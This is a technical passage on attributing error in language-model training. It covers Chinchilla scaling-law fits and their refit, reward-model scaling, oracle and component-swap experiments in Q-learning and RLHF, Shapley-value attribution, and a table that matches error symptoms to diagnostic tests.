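The best-known formula of this kind comes from pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to about 16 billion parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They fitted

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta},$$

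where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. They derived this form by splitting the expected loss much as Bottou and Bousquet did. $E$ is the floor, the irreducible error of predicting text. The model-size term $A/N^\alpha$ stands for approximation error. The data term $B/D^\beta$ covers both estimation and optimisation error. The formula can't separate those two, because each model made only about one pass through its data, so fewer tokens also meant fewer training steps.

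Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed about 240 of the original results from a published chart and refitted the formula. The table gives the value of each term for Chinchilla. Its middle column uses more precise constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues found in the original paper's source file.

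| | Original, as published | Original, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor $E$ | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| $A$ and $\alpha$ | 406.4 and 0.34 | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| $B$ and $\beta$ | 410.7 and 0.28 | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Model-size term | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The refit roughly halves the data term and adds 0.12 to the floor, although the predicted loss barely changes. This affects whether to add data or parameters. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N\times D$, so doubling the data takes about as much compute as doubling the parameters. Under the unrounded original constants, doubling the data would lower Chinchilla's loss by 0.025 and doubling the parameters by 0.018. Under the refit, each would lower it by 0.017. The compute-optimal ratio at this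 scale is about 70 training tokens per parameter under the original constants and about 20 under the refit.

The original fit was wrong mainly because of its own optimisation error. One of its lead authors confirmed that the team had averaged the fitting errors over runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting procedure stop too early. Rounding $\beta$ to 0.28 added to the error by inflating the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

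The refit is better but still imprecise, because the standard error of its floor is 0.03, or 40% of the data term. Both fits also extrapolate, because Chinchilla has over four times as many parameters as the largest model used to fit them and was trained on nearly three times as many tokens. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives a third set of constants, from a different collection of text, and forces the two exponents to be equal. For a model of Chinchilla's size, these constants give terms of 0.078 and 0.077. The near-equality of the terms only weakly supports the refit, because equal exponents make the two terms equal whenever parameters and data are optimally balanced.

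The advice about balancing data and model size is more reliable than the split of the loss into terms. Hoffmann and colleagues also reached a ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter without that split, by comparing models that used the same amount of computation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the guidance still holds under various changes to the original analysis. A developer choosing between more data and a larger model may therefore do better to try both at small scale than to rely on the fitted terms.

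A scaling fit also assumes that every run was well tuned. Hoffmann and colleagues found that performance was clearly worse when they planned the learning-rate schedule for a run more than 25% longer than the actual one. If a developer tunes large models less carefully than small ones, the fit will attribute the error from poor tuning to model size or data. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) notes that a fit in both $N$ and $D$ needs an accurate minimum loss at many combinations of the two, so its search also covers learning rates and batch sizes.

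### Scaling fits for reward models

An early fit for reward models appears in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). For models trained on helpfulness comparisons, it gives

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 0.72+0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}}+0.015\log\frac{D}{80{,}000},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is now the size of the preference dataset. Doubling the data therefore adds about twice as much accuracy as doubling the parameters. The formula has no ceiling, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining errors come from random labels. On a second dataset, of summaries, performance changed too abruptly with model size for a simple formula to work.

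*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) also fits a curve with no floor, meaning no loss that remains however large the model is. Its fitted validation loss is $0.9\,N^{-0.0425}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, and the fit explains 98.9% of the variation. Taken literally, this attributes the whole loss to model size, since enough parameters would reduce it to zero. The close fit is not evidence for that, because over a hundredfold range of sizes, a curve whose floor is half the starting loss can match this one at both ends and differ from it by only 0.6% in the middle. To estimate the floor, a developer needs a much wider range of sizes or separate evidence, such as repeated labels on the same pairs.

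Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *WorldPM*. They trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million comparisons built from users' votes on answers at StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They then measured the loss on several kinds of test.

- On pairs in which one response was well written but flawed, more data reduced the loss at every model size.
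- On questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, more data steadily helped the 72-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model's loss rose on some of the harder tests, and the smallest model improved on none.
- On people's or GPT-4's preferences, more data did not reduce the loss at any size.

The second result contradicts the additive formula, in which extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for every model. The third shows how a developer could mistake a flat curve for irreducible error. Wang and colleagues found that the crowdsourced and GPT-4 labels were sensitive to length and formatting, while their larger reward models relied less on these features. After they adjusted for style, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one, except on the GPT-4 labels. More data still didn't help, and they did not determine why.

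Separate learning curves for different kinds of pair can also show progress that an average would obscure. In Wang and colleagues' validation data, accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer response reached 82% very early and then stayed level. Accuracy on pairs where people preferred the shorter response started at 57% and kept rising with more data.

Aouad and colleagues fitted the peak gold reward separately for each size of reward model, so their formula describes how the peak changes with data but doesn't divide the error between data and size. They did isolate label noise by replacing exact labels with random ones that differed on 33.6% of pairs, while keeping the starting weights, the order of the comparisons and the test responses fixed. The peak reward still grew with data in roughly the same way.

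### Replacing one part at a time

Ideally, the replacement is an oracle, a part that gives the exact answer. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) used oracles in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* to study Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action by repeatedly applying the Bellman operator to its own estimates. They chose eight problems, including several grid worlds, that were small enough that they could compute the true values.

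The study compared three versions of the method. The exact version had access to every reward and transition, so it had no sampling error. The second version learned from samples. The third drew its samples from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that practical systems also use.

In the exact version, small networks earned lower returns. Fu and colleagues compared the values these networks learned with the closest approximation to the true values that the same network could represent. The gap was often large, so the limited model class was only part of the problem. The rest may come from inherent Bellman error, because a small network may be able to represent the final values but not the intermediate estimates. A larger network therefore helped with both the final values and the intermediate estimates. Although theory allows values to grow out of control, they did so in only 0.9%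 of the experiments.

Sampling error also mattered, since more samples gave higher returns. To see how much a better stopping rule could help, the researchers trained each update to convergence and used an oracle to pick the best intermediate network. The gain was modest, which suggests that no practical rule would add much in these problems. Larger networks still did better overall, because a small model class did more harm than overfitting.

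Fu and colleagues found little relation between returns and how much the training distribution shifted from one update to the next. Shift may still harm reward models, because they measured it in the exact version, where training covers every state and only the weights on those states change. A policy in RLHF can produce responses unlike any in the preference data.

The final comparison combined all the sources of error. It varied how much weight training gave to each state and action, and measured returns as a share of an expert policy's return.

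| Weighting | Networks with 16 units per layer | Networks with 64 units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all states and actions | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| By how often the current policy visits them | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Prioritised replay, which favours large errors | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Equal weighting was among the best choices in the exact version but among the worst with sampling error present. A larger network raised returns under prioritised replay but lowered them under the current policy's weighting. These are averages over only five seeds, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the reversal for equal weighting is large. A developer who relies on an oracle test can therefore misjudge a part's value in the full system.

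No one has an oracle for a chatbot's true reward, so in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) swapped in the best alternatives they could obtain. They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter chat model, and scored each version on 11 benchmarks.

| Change, each added to the last | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.8 | – |
| Train with DPO on UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +4.2 |
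| Use PPO instead of DPO | 62.2 | +1.2 |
| Use a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of 13 billion | 62.8 | +0.6 |
| Mix in more mathematics and coding prompts | 62.4 | −0.4 |

Ivison and colleagues conclude that preference data matter most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. That ranking depends on which alternatives they tried. They tested 14 preference datasets, which gave average scores from 51.5 to 61.0, but only four reward models. Swapping one component can also change several sources of error at once. Moving from DPO to PPO changes the training algorithm, but it also adds a separate reward model and fresh responses, so we can't credit the gain to better optimisation alone.

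The four reward models differed in size and in training data. Two were trained only on UltraFeedback and two on a mixture of datasets. Ivison and colleagues tested each on the RewardBench benchmark, in best-of-16 sampling, and as the reward for PPO.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | Average after PPO | GSM after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
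| 13 billion, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70 billion, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70 billion, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the worst policy on average. All three alternatives to the first reward model beat it on RewardBench and in best-of-16 sampling, but only one improved the trained policy. The best-of-16 gains look larger partly because they cover only the benchmarks that require long answers. Even so, a developer who replaces a reward model should measure the final policy.

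### Why gains do not add up

Suppose a system scores 50. With a better reward model it scores 60, with a better policy class 55, and with both 80. Improving the reward model adds 10 points if done first and 25 if done second. Improving the policy class adds 5 or 20. The separate gains add up to 15, but the joint gain is 30. This can happen when the old policy class can't produce the responses that the better reward model favours, and the old reward model doesn't reward the better policy class for producing them.

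The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, divides the joint gain by averaging each part's contribution over all possible orders. With two parts there are two orders, so

$$\text{reward model}=\frac{(60-50)+(80-55)}{2}=17.5,\qquad \text{policy class}=\frac{(55-50)+(80-60)}{2}=12.5.$$

These add up to 30, but neither figure predicts the result of a particular repair. A developer who repairs only the reward model will gain 10 points, not 17.5. The calculation also requires a score for every combination of old and new parts, which means scoring 32 systems if there are five parts. The classical split of excess risk avoids the ambiguity by applying restrictions in a fixed order, first to the model class, then to the data, then to the optimisation.

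Gains can also overlap. Wang and colleagues tested whether training on forum votes still helped a 7-billion-parameter reward model after fine-tuning on ordinary preference data. They used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses and scored the choices on Arena Hard, a benchmark with an AI judge.

| | Fine-tuned on 7,000 comparisons | Fine-tuned on 800,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Without forum training | 65.9 | 72.4 |
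| With forum training | 70.3 | 74.6 |

Separately, forum training adds 4.4 points and the larger dataset 6.5, but together they add 8.7 instead of 10.9. Each partly makes up for the lack of the other. (The two preference datasets came from different sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the number of labels.)

In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model raised the GSM score by 5.0 points with UltraFeedback but by only 0.5 with the mixture. By Shapley value, the larger size raises the score by 2.75 points and switching from UltraFeedback to the mixture lowers it by 4.25. But every GSM score they report is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 questions. Each score would then have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the interaction between size and data could easily be chance.

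The starting policy also matters. The extra mathematics and coding prompts lowered Tülu 2's scores by an average of 0.4 points, but lowered those of a similar model based on Llama 3 8B by 6.9 points. Most of the larger drop came from a few categories, including reasoning, where the score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. A failed training run could explain the larger drop, so a developer would need to repeat the run before attributing the drop to the prompts.

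### Matching symptoms to tests

The table pairs each source of error with a symptom and a test. A positive result makes that source more likely, but no test rules out every other explanation.

| Symptom | Test | Likely source | What the test can't distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model agrees with annotators but not with experts | Have experts relabel a sample of pairs, then retrain on their labels | Labels | Annotators' mistakes from different values, or from mistakes the experts share |
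| Held-out loss is well above training loss | Train on half the comparisons, then on all of them, with several seeds | Too little data | More examples from more training steps, or a shortage of labels from noisy labels |
| Training loss stays high, and more data barely helps | Train a larger model, or adjust more layers of the existing one, on the same data | Model class | Greater capacity from better pretraining or easier optimisation |
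| The reward model is accurate on old responses but not on the current policy's | Label some current responses, add them to the data and retrain | Shift | Missing coverage from a model class that can't fit old and new responses together |
| The policy's learned reward is still rising, or is below that of best-of-$n$ | Train longer, from several seeds and with different settings | Optimisation | Poor settings from a reward model that barely separates likely responses, or from a limited policy class |

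The symptoms can also mislead. Randomness in the labels keeps training loss high even for a perfect reward model, so the developer should compare that loss with the lowest achievable loss, estimated by having the same pairs labeled repeatedly. Accuracy may also fall on the current policy's responses because they are more alike and so harder to rank. Suppose a reward model matches experts on 80% of old pairs and 65% of new ones. If two experts agree with each other on 90% of the old pairs but only 70% of the new ones, harder pairs could explain much of the drop in accuracy.

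Relabelling won't fix every error that comes from the preference data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) examines reward models that learn to rely on surface cues because those cues predict the preferred response in the training data. A reward model can learn the wrong rule this way even if every label is correct. The paper's method estimates how giving more weight to each training pair would change the loss on different parts of the RM-Bench benchmark. Developers can use these estimates to find the pairs that encourage or discourage the shortcut.

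Without an oracle for the true reward, a developer can start by tracking the learned reward and having experts compare saved versions of the policy. If the learned reward isn't rising, the first thing to check is optimisation. If it is rising but the experts don't prefer the newer versions, the reward model is more likely at fault, and the tests for labels, data, model class and shift are worth running. With 400 independent comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.5 points, so a true rate of 55% is only just detectable. Detecting a rate of 52% with the same confidence takes 2,500 comparisons.

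Experts can share blind spots too, so the developer should include some tasks with checkable answers, such as programs with thorough hidden tests. These tasks can expose a reward model that favours persuasive mistakes, but they are little help in assessing tone or personal advice. The developer can also rehearse the whole process with a gold reward model in place of the annotators. This makes it possible to measure the effect of every swap exactly, but it leaves out mistakes that people make and the gold model doesn't.

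A rehearsal also lets the developer check the tests by planting a known fault. For example, the developer could flip a fifth of the labels and run every test in the table. The test for too little data may well come out positive, because extra comparisons help average out random flips. If it does, a positive result on the real system would be a reason to compare the costs of more labels and cleaner ones.
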